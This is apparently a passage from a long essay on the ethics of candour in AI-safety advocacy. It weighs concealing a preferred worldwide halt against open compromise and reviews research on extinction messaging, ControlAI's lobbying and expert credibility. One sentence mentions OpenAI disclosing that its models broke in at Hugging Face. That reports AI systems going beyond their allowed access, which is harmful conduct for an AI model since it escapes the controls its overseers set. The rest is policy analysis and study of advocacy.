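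Greenblatt also showed why somebody could sincerely put regulation ahead of a pause. Under Leahy and Alfour's post he gave rough estimates of the chance of doom in four situations:

| Situation | Chance of doom |
|---|---|
| No particular measure assumed | 35% |
| A pause on scaling by executive order in 2024 | 25% |
| A good regulatory agency, created by law in 2024, that enforces something like scaling policies | 5% |
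| A strong international pause on all AI-related progress for ten years or more, starting with chips | 3% |

He warned that he hadn't thought hard about the numbers. They also reflect that a world able to agree on such measures would probably be doing other sensible things. Still, anyone who believed the numbers would have good reason to campaign for the agency, which would remove 30 of the 35 percentage points and is much easier to get than the worldwide pause. The worldwide pause would remove 32 points and the simple pause 10.

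Collman doubted the 5% because it depends on the rules forcing companies to stop in time, and he thought everybody might die before a stop looked clearly necessary. Without objective tests that all the companies had accepted, any of them could say that the danger was fairly high but that one company pausing by itself wouldn't help. If he is right, the agency is worth much less, and the worldwide halt is a much better option. The two sides therefore disagreed about AI and institutions as well as honesty.

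Evan Hubinger of Anthropic came closest to the person Leahy and Alfour had in mind. He wrote that he would "absolutely press" a magic button that stopped all progress towards AGI for 50 years. He was happy to say so, but didn't think everyone needed to. He argued that scientists helped the climate cause by saying that warming was real, and that pressuring them to endorse an end to economic growth damaged it. He concluded that advocates should be frank about the danger but shouldn't have to endorse a policy that would work only by magic. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands an endorsement. It is a weaker reply to someone who asks advocates only to say that a halt would be best if countries could agree on one, since advocates can say that and recommend something else in the same sentence.

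### The case for asking for less

Holden Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, stated his full aims at length in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). The piece opens by disclosing that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause on making general AI more capable, on building the chips most useful for large training runs, and on the algorithmic advances that help with either. The pause might last for decades, with small steps forward whenever people could show that the next one was safe.

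But Karnofsky didn't campaign for this pause, because he feared a campaign would achieve only part of it. Some countries might pause while their researchers moved elsewhere. A ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their algorithms and stockpile chips, and progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Loopholes might drive careful developers out of the field and leave it to careless ones. Still, he thought an American moratorium passed by the legislature with broad public support would probably be good even without international enforcement, while a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next president was likely to cancel it. He wasn't confident in either judgement.

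He preferred to build agreement on conditions for pausing. People who think the danger is distant, or that safety research will keep up, can still accept that a company should stop if a test shows its model is dangerous. Supporters of conditional pauses also argue that resistance is weaker because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing, and that safety researchers get to study more capable models before work stops. They add that the public may become more willing to accept a long pause if the evidence of danger grows. Some of them also oppose mass campaigns, because they expect the public to take up a simple slogan and companies to respond with whatever looks safe, much as governments banned plastic straws.

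A conditional pause is harder to explain than an unconditional one and easier for companies to game, and it works only as well as its tests. The lack of a reliable test for good behaviour, which Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind admitted in 2026, is a serious problem for such a plan.

A commenter reasonably asked how far Karnofsky's financial interests had influenced his preference for scaling policies over an immediate pause. Readers could ask this because he had disclosed both the interests and the pause he would like. He worried that his lack of campaigning "could be confused with opposition to outcomes I actually support". He also wrote that company policies weren't enough, and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than whatever companies imposed on themselves. He compromises openly, asking for less than he wants while stating his larger aim and explaining the difference.

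### Soares on naming the real fear

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, thinks compromise usually goes wrong earlier, when people decide which danger to talk about. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalls a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. In reply, the official described much bigger worries, such as superintelligence wiping everybody out, and thought the process could start within three years.

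Soares uses "courage" to mean saying plainly what you believe, not being rude. A speaker can still tell a senator "you don't have to agree with me" and offer to work together on other things. To meet his standard, the speaker must name the central problem and say how bad they think it is. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone meets it by calling the race to build it ridiculously risky, but not by talking about unlikely "tail risks" or saying that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention.

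Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. A friend who helped write the bill thought the veto proved him wrong, since an even milder bill might have survived. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance talked about AI as an ordinary industry, and about regulation as a burden that would help China or protect the biggest companies. They hadn't understood that anyone was worried about extinction. He thinks the bill's modest demands made that worry hard to believe, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for much more than annual reports.

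Soares admits that the veto fits both theories and so can't decide between them. He offers better evidence from the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book that he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. That is a surprisingly good response, though from a very small group. He also reports that most elected officials declined to comment, and that members of Congress who praised the book privately weren't yet willing to do so in public. Their reluctance suggests that candour still had a political price in 2025. (ControlAI, a campaign group whose director had also worked at Conjecture, has since reported success in taking a blunt message to lawmakers.)

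Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He couldn't see who would have switched to supporting the bill because it was stronger, and surely not the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, openly aimed at preventing extinction, rather than the same one with extra restrictions. He remembered expecting such a bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he said this might be hindsight. So they may have disagreed less about the bill's chances than about its purpose. Shlegeris wanted a law that reduced the risk somewhat, while Soares feared that a mild law would lead politicians to think annual reports could solve the problem.

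Another commenter defended sounding less certain than Soares wanted, arguing that somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% rather than 90% has to take seriously the ways a movement to stop AI could make things worse. The commenter compared such a movement to the Iranian leftists who confidently declared that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should end. They were right in a sense, but what mattered was what replaced the regime. On this view, "stop" is too vague to be an honest summary of what the speaker wants. The commenter still resolved to say more consistently that people obviously shouldn't be doing this, while also explaining the complications.

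### The view from Washington

People who talk to politicians professionally see costs of openness that outsiders can easily miss. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), habryka and OliviaJ discussed the charge of lying soon after it appeared. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and used to make a very similar complaint, but had become more sympathetic to government staff since moving to Washington. One reason was a second-hand report that a congressional office had taken somebody less seriously after they mentioned extinction. Another was that getting from "AI might take over" to a particular policy takes a longer explanation than a short meeting allows. OliviaJ was often tempted to mention the larger fear briefly and then talk about whatever was true and easiest to connect to the request.

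Eli Tyre, who had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating a grant, described another drawback in his comment on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Some newcomers to Washington pitch a licensing scheme and reveal that they don't know what is politically possible. The congressional staff are polite in the meeting but laugh about it later over drinks. When an established organisation proposes something similar six months later, the staff already associate the idea with fools. Advocates call this "poisoning the well", and Tyre thought the effect was real.

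It also gives the established groups a reason to silence everyone else. Tyre suspected that they pressed newcomers to keep their stranger beliefs to themselves, and that this stopped the Overton window from moving. He was alarmed that advisers who believed superintelligence might come within a few years were not saying so to the officials who could act on it. But he had far less experience of government than the people he was criticising, and he didn't want to punish them for following a different standard.

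OliviaJ also worried about tone. Advocates often say that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that government must balance innovation with safety. They don't sound like people who think everyone might die, though OliviaJ wouldn't call this lying. Officials may put the phrase "catastrophic risk" in a press release without taking a 10% chance of catastrophe seriously. But a grave tone can get a speaker ridiculed, and OliviaJ didn't claim to know which effect was larger.

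habryka and OliviaJ mostly agreed about where to draw the line. Both accepted that people may leave out extinction when there is too much to explain. OliviaJ disliked it when people played down their own estimate of the danger, or told everyone else to stay away from journalists. habryka objected most to advisers who asked others to hide their beliefs and connections. He thought that the public would find it very hard to trust such people again after catching them, and feared a reaction like the anti-communist purges of the 1950s. He allowed that secrecy is right in some circumstances, as it was for people resisting the Nazis, but he set the bar high. It isn't enough to have considered someone's objections and found them mistaken. There must be a serious prospect that they would do something quite unreasonable if they knew the truth.

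One reader, in *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution; re*, suggested how advocates could meet that standard in an ordinary meeting. They could say, in terms the listener can follow, that human survival is at stake, and explain how the proposal also helps with problems the listener already cares about. Then they could listen, without feeling obliged to convert them. The reader admitted having little experience of such meetings, but the advice takes little time to follow, and lack of time was OliviaJ's main difficulty.

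### What one adviser might say

Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and wants a worldwide halt. A legislative committee is considering a bill that would make AI companies report safety incidents, as California's law now does. The adviser testifies in favour of the bill and of nothing else.

If the chair asks whether the adviser would like anything stricter, and the adviser says this bill is enough, the adviser is lying. None of the writers discussed here defends that. Tyre, who is lenient about omissions, calls a false answer to a direct question very bad, partly because it makes speaking truthfully harder for everyone with the same view.

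Suppose instead that the adviser calls the bill a sensible middle way between those who would stop AI and those who would do nothing. The description may be literally accurate, but it misleads by omission, because the committee will conclude that the adviser rejects a halt. Leahy and Alfour would call it lying. Greenblatt wouldn't, judging by his defence of ARC's similar phrase, although he came to think that ARC should have said more. In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate* (2022), the philosopher Matthew Chrisman distinguishes sincerity from what he calls discursive integrity, which roughly means standing by the same commitments from one audience to the next. An adviser who tells friends that only a halt will do, and tells legislators that the bill strikes the right balance, lacks discursive integrity.

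A vaguer answer is harder to classify, as in one exchange at a 2023 Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters asked about the risk from artificial general intelligence and how likely it was to matter soon. Jason Matheny, who headed the research institute RAND, began with "I don't know" and went on to recommend audits and controls on computing power. habryka thought Matheny believed more than he had said, and took this as evidence that quiet advocates don't become franker when asked directly. Arthur Conmy, another researcher, replied that Peters had really been asking about timing. Ben Pace of LessWrong thought Matheny had avoided the question, and called this hiding rather than lying. Hubinger was disappointed by the answer but considered "lying" a stretch.

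They were all guessing at what Matheny privately believed. The imaginary adviser is an easier case because we know their estimate is 30%. Saying only "I don't know" misleads the committee. "Nobody knows, but my own guess is 30%" would be just as modest and more informative.

Suppose nobody asks, and the adviser talks only about reporting deadlines and what should count as an incident. Tyre regards this silence as normal in politics, and OliviaJ leans towards accepting it. Leahy and Alfour would still call it lying if it predictably left the committee with a false belief, and Soares would call it cowardly. Whether the silence is acceptable depends largely on why the committee invited the adviser. A lawyer invited to explain the deadlines may stay silent about extinction. An expert invited to explain how dangerous AI is is like the house seller with the wet cellar, because the committee is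 relying on that expert to mention the worst danger and would be misled if it were left out.

Finally, the adviser could say: "I would prefer a worldwide halt, which this committee can't order. The bill is worth passing even if you think I'm wrong, because officials should hear about accidents early." Everybody in the dispute could accept this open compromise as honest, but they disagree about whether the adviser has a duty to the committee to be this open. Leahy and Alfour think so. Greenblatt thinks that stating one's ideal policy is often good, but that nobody should punish people for leaving it out. Mentioning the halt might also defeat the bill, since opponents could present incident reporting as the start of a ban. That is a real drawback, but legislators who think the bill might lead to a ban have reason to want to know whether its supporters hope for one.

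### Could the plan survive publication?

Philosophers have long argued about whether a good policy may depend on secrecy. The main works on this question don't discuss AI, but they bear directly on the adviser's choice.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for actions that affect other people's rights. Such an action is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would make everyone resist and cause it to fail. Kant thought this resistance would show that the action is unjust to the people it affects. Passing the test doesn't prove that an action is right, because a powerful ruler can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway.

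Kant was strict about lies, but he didn't think that people must say everything they believe. In a 1766 letter to the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, he wrote that he was convinced of many things he would never have the courage to say, but that he would never say anything he didn't think. The adviser can therefore keep quiet and still pass Kant's test. The adviser would fail it by planning to get incident reporting passed as the first step towards a halt and hiding that purpose because legislators would otherwise vote against the bill. An adviser who supports incident reporting for its own sake, even if no halt ever follows, would pass.

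Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, judged actions by how much good they do, and he saw that publicity can change the amount. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he concluded that it may be right to do something, or to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to recommend it openly. He thought this doctrine, which he called esoteric morality, should itself stay mostly secret. Bernard Williams later mocked it as "Government House utilitarianism", a morality for colonial governors who think they know better than the people they rule.

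Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They argue that anyone who judges actions by their consequences must accept that secrecy is sometimes right, even if that feels uncomfortable, because openness sometimes has bad consequences. On their view, an adviser who really could save the world by concealing a plan shouldn't reject the plan merely because it is secret.

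But Sidgwick's argument applies only if the secret can be kept, and advocates argue about their tactics on public websites that journalists read. By October 2023, Politico had published articles portraying effective altruists in Washington as a hidden network. If habryka is right that lost trust is very hard to recover, a follower of Sidgwick who weighed the consequences carefully would usually tell the adviser to be open. The disagreement with Kant remains when a secret could be kept and would do a great deal of good. Kant's test condemns rebellion even against a tyrant, because rebels can't announce their plans beforehand, while habryka makes an exception for people resisting the Nazis.

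Singer's own practice is closer to an open compromise than to esoteric morality. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), he argued that people in rich countries ought to give far more to the poor than almost any of them do. He then asked most comfortably off readers for about 5% of their income, because he expected a lower standard to raise more money. He stated both standards in the book and explained why he asked only for the lower one.

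## What is known about whether candour persuades?

Singer's choice of 5% rests on a guess about how people behave, and advocates of AI restrictions rely on similar guesses. Soares expects officials to respond well to being told plainly that everyone might die. Shlegeris expects a stricter bill to lose votes. The moral case for candour doesn't depend on which of them is right, but many advocates would change what they say if they knew the answer.

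"Persuade" can refer to four results. Listeners may come to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They may become willing to do something about it, such as signing a petition. They may trust the speaker more, or less. And a legislature may pass a law. People often cite evidence about beliefs or petitions when arguing about laws, where it proves much less.

Belief that AI is dangerous is already widespread, if Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) is right. But Wiblin (2026) points out in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that AI isn't yet extremely important to most of the people who think it is advancing dangerously fast.

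Research on climate change shows how far these results can diverge. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief by 2.3%, and a gloomy message made people 12.1% more willing to share information on social media. But none of them increased the amount people did of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it.

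### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

The best-known evidence that candour works on politicians comes from the campaign group ControlAI. Its strategy was devised by Gabriel Alfour, who in 2023 had accused other advocates of lying. The group emails lawmakers it has never met, briefs them in person about superintelligence and extinction, and asks for their public support. Alfour says many experts had warned against this because they thought politicians wouldn't be receptive to talk of extinction or binding regulation. Some had recommended talking about current issues instead.

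In February 2026, Alfour reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 had supported its campaign. He also credited the campaign with two House of Lords debates that January, about extinction risk and a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. He concluded that persuasion is the easiest step. In his experience, most lawmakers had never heard of the problem, and once somebody explained it, they cared because they wanted to stay alive.

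If every supporter had attended a briefing, up to three quarters of the lawmakers briefed went on to give their support. That is a very high rate for a message that was thought impossible to say openly. But a lawmaker who answers a stranger's email about AI and agrees to meet is probably more worried than most. Alfour adds that ControlAI had tried conventional campaigning first, with unclear results, and did noticeably better after it switched. AI was also becoming more capable and more prominent in the news during those years, which may explain some of the improvement.

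A critic who commented on Alfour's account counted only 35 supporters in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic picked five of the MPs at random and searched for what they had said about AI. One of them, Ben Lake, had given a speech about the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found nothing or remarks about deepfakes, the chatbot Grok's sexualised images of women, or data centres. The critic also found an early day motion, a kind of petition for MPs, which 33 MPs had signed on 3 February. The similar numbers suggested to the critic that a fair number of MPs dislike AI in general and will readily sign something against it.

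Alfour replied that he had wanted to show that the experts were wrong about the Overton window, not to write an impact report. He also complained that the critic had ignored the briefings and the debates. The critic apologised for forgetting the debates but still wasn't impressed, since the Lords have little power and debate five to ten subjects every working day. The critic added that holding briefings doesn't show that they achieved anything, and would have been persuaded if a good number of MPs had treated an AI takeover as one of their main issues.

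Alfour is right about the experts. If they said that no politician would support a group that talks openly about extinction, the 112 politicians who have done so show they were wrong, whichever legislature those politicians sit in. But he also criticised people who work in AI companies' safety teams, testing organisations and quieter policy groups, on the grounds that his approach works and theirs doesn't. He has no comparison to support that claim, because nobody briefed a similar set of lawmakers in the quieter way and recorded what they did next.

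Another commenter doubted that signatures predict much. The commenter argued that information may be enough to get someone to sign a vague statement, but that a law that stops companies from making a lot of money requires people to accept the worldview behind it. Alfour answered that he wants a series of public political actions, each harder and more important than the last. A signature is a sensible first step, but the campaign can't yet show how many supporters will take the harder ones.

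The campaign is also better evidence that naming the danger persuades people than that naming the full policy does. On its web page *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, ControlAI says openly that prohibiting the development of superintelligence can prevent the risk. But its petition, on the page *Sign our open statement*, calls for "binding rules to prevent the development of dangerous AI models", which somebody could sign while opposing a ban on superintelligence. The page lists more than 200,000 public supporters and over 100 British lawmakers. Alfour likewise described the 112 as supporting a campaign about binding regulation, extinction risks and superintelligence, which doesn't show that all 112 favour a ban.

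### Why extinction scored 14 out of 100

Evidence about the general public is less encouraging for people who want to lead with extinction. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published a trial with 3,467 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned people readings about various harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. They registered their plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, gives the main scores. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and harm to relationships 38. Human extinction came last with 14.

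Extinction scored 14 and the top theme, environmental harm, scored exactly 100, so the scale is probably relative to the best performer. If so, extinction did about a seventh as well as environmental harm. The 14 is not the percentage of readers who were ready to act. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence of willingness to act than a stated intention, but the total covers readers of every theme, so it doesn't show which themes moved people to sign.

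The groups may also have been fairly small. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned eight groups in each country. If the British trial kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people. With a quarter of them signing, a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups could plausibly be due to chance. The themes in the middle of the table could therefore easily change order if the trial were repeated. Social Change Lab also warned in the proposal that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilise anyone outside it.

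The finding that extinction messages did worst is better supported, because an earlier test had the same result. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages on several themes with 1,063 people, and those about existential risk did worst. According to *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal by a communications specialist, this was true in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children did best.

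Social Change Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now, and on harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. A superintelligence that may arrive in a few years fits all of these conditions poorly. Stantcheva, Algan and colleagues (2025) lend some support to the finding about anger, since they found that it affects people's views on policy much more strongly than fear does. But *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action*, which covers 17 interventions and 31,324 American adults, found that the biggest increases in climate advocacy came from interventions that produced both negative emotions, such as anger and guilt, and positive ones, such as hope and pride. Anxiety also predicted engagement, so fear isn't useless, at least on a subject where people also see something to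 hope for.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three further explanations: people push away thoughts of their own death, they find it hard to imagine change that keeps accelerating, and a story in which everybody dies has no victim to rescue and no part for the reader to play. The last is perhaps the most useful to campaigners, because they can do something about it. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that the task is "persuading people that they can make a difference", not persuading them that superintelligence is bad.

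The wording of a message matters as well. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about AI caused more concern when they had an identifiable victim, and the vividness of the stories explained the effect. The most compelling story featured a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. Anthropocene's *Many people believe climate change is happening but most don't act* (2025) reports that, in climate research, the best way to motivate people was to have them imagine a future that involved themselves and those close to them. A dry paragraph about extinction might therefore score 14 where a better one would score 40, which is still far below the score for water and electricity bills.

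The news can change the scores too. During the peak week of the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, Social Change Lab's participants wrote much more angrily about child safety. The trial also took place in March, before OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face, so losing control of AI may have seemed a more remote danger then than it does now.

The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. About 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, the largest protest yet specifically about the risks of AI, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is poor because signing a petition takes far less time than marching. The march also didn't test the extinction message alone. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI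 organised it with a group that campaigns on AI's existing harms, and each supplied about half of the marchers.

These results do not really conflict with ControlAI's. The essay praises ControlAI's work with parliamentarians and objects only to using warnings of extinction to build mass pressure. Unlike somebody reading a survey text, a lawmaker in a private briefing has time to ask questions and some power to act on the answers.

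More importantly, Social Change Lab's trial compared subjects, and a speaker can be candid or evasive about any of them, so it didn't test the effect of candour. Its results could help a campaigner who sincerely cares about both jobs and extinction decide which to mention first, but they don't show what would happen if an adviser who privately wants a worldwide halt admitted it.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from other harms?

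Researchers who work on the present harms of AI, such as biased hiring decisions, have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. If they are right, candour would harm other people's causes even when it helped the speaker's own. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025).

In three preregistered survey experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more in every case.

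This is good evidence against the complaint as a claim about what people think. It is also some of the clearest evidence that talking about catastrophe can increase belief in it, although Hoes and Gilardi measured concern soon after people saw a few headlines, and the effect might fade. The complaint could still be right about institutions, which the experiment didn't test. A person can worry about two problems at once, but a legislative committee has limited time for hearings, and money a funder spends on one problem can't be spent on another.

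### What does an expert lose by taking sides?

Some advocates stay quiet about their preferred policy because they want people to see them as neutral experts. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that high expert credibility is one of the safety community's strongest assets, and he worries that a badly run popular movement could destroy it. Psychologists have studied a similar fear among climate scientists.

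In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. In the mildest version he only reported a finding. In others he went further, for example by describing the dangers or urging people to act, and in two he recommended a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from power stations or building more nuclear power stations. Readers found him about equally credible in every version except the one calling for more nuclear power, which lowered his credibility. No version reduced trust in climate scientists as a group.

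Recommending a specific policy did no harm in itself, since the climate scientist's call for carbon limits was as specific as his call for nuclear plants. The choice of policy seems to have mattered, but two policies are too few to show why. Readers may have disliked nuclear power, or they may have been surprised to hear a climate scientist recommend it.

*Controversy Matters* (2017), a follow-up by Lindsey Beall and colleagues, examined how 2,453 Americans responded to scientists who spoke about flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather. Recommending a solution sometimes raised a scientist's credibility, and in one case lowered it. Part of the effect depended on whether readers thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

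Taking sides between parties damages trust more. Floyd Zhang's *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) reports an experiment in which some Americans learned that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less, wanted less of its information about COVID-19, and lost some trust in scientists generally. Biden supporters barely changed their views of either.

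A speaker can also persuade people while becoming less popular. DeWeerdt (2025), in *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, describes research on what researchers call the climate activist's dilemma, in which extreme protests can make people more concerned about the climate but less fond of the protesters. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports similarly mixed results from a British randomised trial. People who read an article about such protests were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems, and slightly more likely to support environmental policies. However, they were less likely to call themselves environmentalists, and their concern about climate change stayed the same.

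People's stated preferences are a poor guide to what moves them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with Extinction Rebellion UK that reached over 350,000 Facebook users. People said they preferred polite invitations, but urgent instructions worked better. Congressional staff who wince at the word "extinction" might still remember it, but those who have to work with an advocate for years may care more about manners than someone scrolling past an advertisement does.

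### From climate scientists to AI experts

AI campaigners often borrow from climate research because there is so much of it. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that AI safety might learn from the climate movement. A reader of *Messages, frames and messengers* wondered whether the comparison with climate was "doing too much work", given how much the audiences and the questions of legitimacy differ.

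The general finding that experts can recommend a policy without losing credibility probably carries over to AI, because nothing about it seems specific to climate. The economist Abel Brodeur and his colleagues got compatible results in an experiment on AI. Negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulating it, and it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. If the messenger matters that little, an AI expert who loses some credibility by being candid may still be nearly as persuasive.

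The finding gives much weaker support to an expert who wants a worldwide halt. Carbon limits were a familiar policy in 2017, and most climate scientists agreed about the problem they addressed. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and many people have never heard of a moratorium on superintelligence. The nuclear version suggests that an unpopular or surprising proposal can reduce a speaker's credibility, and a proposal for a halt enforced by airstrikes would surprise people more than one for a nuclear power station. Many AI experts also work for the companies they want to restrict. Listeners may find them more believable because they are arguing against their employers' interests, or may suspect them of trying to shut out smaller rivals.

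A halt could also become a partisan cause. The Sanders–Casar bill came from the left, but Steve Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, so the idea is not yet identified with either party. If one party adopts it, Zhang's results will be more relevant than Kotcher's.

How the expert says it also matters. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and burn them down. Sherman said he regretted the language. He could have stated his fear and his wish to close the laboratories just as fully without mentioning arson, so advocates need not take this as a warning against candour.

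Kotcher and colleagues couldn't measure the long-term loss of trust that concealment can cause, which matters a great deal in Washington. Their readers saw a single post by a stranger, whereas legislators and their staff meet the same advocates year after year and can look up what those advocates have said to other audiences. If habryka is right that trust lost through concealment is very hard to win back, a ten-minute experiment will make silence look safer than it is.

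### Does any of this lead to laws?

The evidence is weakest on whether candour leads to laws. By the summer of 2026, ControlAI's blunt campaign had won many supporters in Britain but no binding rules, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* described the government's AI bill as stalled. Quieter advocates can cite the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but those laws require much less than ControlAI wants and were passed by different legislatures with different majorities.

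Even persuading the public might not produce a law. *Messages, frames and messengers* estimates that movements typically shift opinion by somewhere between a few percentage points and a little over ten, and that their effects on policy are weaker and more disputed. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared Americans' preferences on nearly 1,800 policy questions with what the government went on to do. They found that average citizens' preferences had almost no influence once they accounted for those of rich people and organised groups. But Paul Burstein's review of the research found that opinion does affect policy, and more so when the public cares strongly about an issue. On that view, campaigners gain more by getting people who already fear AI to treat it as a priority than by convincing the remaining doubters.

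The research supports some of the claims in the dispute and undermines others. A good number of British politicians will listen to people who mention extinction. OliviaJ's report that a congressional office took somebody less seriously after they mentioned it may well be accurate, but it doesn't describe a general rule. Advocates who want to mobilise the general public with a short message probably shouldn't start with extinction, though they needn't worry that mentioning it makes people care less about AI's other harms. Experts can usually recommend a policy without losing credibility, unless their audience finds it objectionable or partisan.

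None of the experiments shows whether advocates help or hurt their case by revealing that they ultimately want a halt. Leahy and Alfour's critics worried most about this, and researchers could test it.

### An experiment with legislators

Suppose an adviser like the one described earlier, who puts the chance of extinction at 30% and would prefer a worldwide halt, offers briefings to state legislators across the United States. The adviser always asks for the same thing, support for a bill on incident reporting. Researchers decide at random which of three versions each legislator hears:

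| Version | What the adviser says besides explaining the bill |
|---|---|
| Guarded | Describes some past incidents |
| Names the danger | Also gives the 30% estimate |
| Fully open | Also gives the 30% estimate and the preference for a halt |

The briefings should be equally long and polite. Comparing the guarded version with the one that names the danger would show whether mentioning extinction makes a briefing more or less persuasive, which is roughly what Soares and OliviaJ disagree about. Comparing the version that names the danger with the fully open one would show the effect of admitting to the larger aim.

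The researchers would then measure all four results. They could ask legislators how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether they would meet the adviser again. For trust, they could borrow questions from *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study in the United States and Britain in which people said whether an approach threatened their freedom to choose, and whether organisations that use it harm their own causes. To measure action, they could count the legislators who co-sponsor the bill and later check the recorded votes. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson did something similar in 2008, when they sent some members of New Mexico's legislature the results of a poll in their own districts and found that those members were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished.

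To test habryka's prediction, the researchers could wait a month and then send half of the guarded group an article in which the adviser calls for a worldwide halt. If those legislators trust the adviser less than the ones who heard about the halt at the first meeting, hiding it was a mistake even if it won a few more sponsors. The adviser would have to be someone who holds these views, and should answer truthfully if a legislator asks about them. Everyone in the guarded group should learn the adviser's full position by the end.

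The experiment would need to be large. If 10% of legislators co-sponsored the bill after one version and 15% after another, the researchers would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would include more than a quarter of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators. Members of the same chamber also talk to one another, so news of the halt would soon reach colleagues who had heard the guarded version. The researchers could prevent most of this by giving everyone in a chamber the same briefing, but the result would be much less precise because there are only 99 chambers.

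## Is it honest to argue for AI limits from harms that are not one's main worry?

In Social Change Lab's trial, reading about extinction made people much less willing to act than reading about environmental damage or lost jobs. A campaigner who fears extinction could reasonably decide to talk about something else. They might ask for a ban on deepfakes, limits on children's chatbots or a halt to new data centres, hoping that the law will also slow dangerous AI, or at least make a broader law easier to pass later.

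Unlike the adviser in the earlier example, who kept quiet about a policy, this campaigner keeps quiet about a reason. The campaigner may sincerely dislike deepfakes and say only true things about them. But the audience will still be wrong about why the campaigner is there, and perhaps about what the campaigner will ask for next.

In American elections, groups on both sides of the fight over AI regulation go further and often run advertisements that don't mention AI at all. Koltai (2026) found this by analysing more than 300 online video campaigns for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. The network that opposes tighter regulation paid for one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The network that wants safety rules also varied its message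 on Trump to suit the voters it was addressing. Its first advertisement in Tennessee did concern technology, promoting a senator's bill on children's online safety alongside an AI bill, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

### The case for starting with nearer harms

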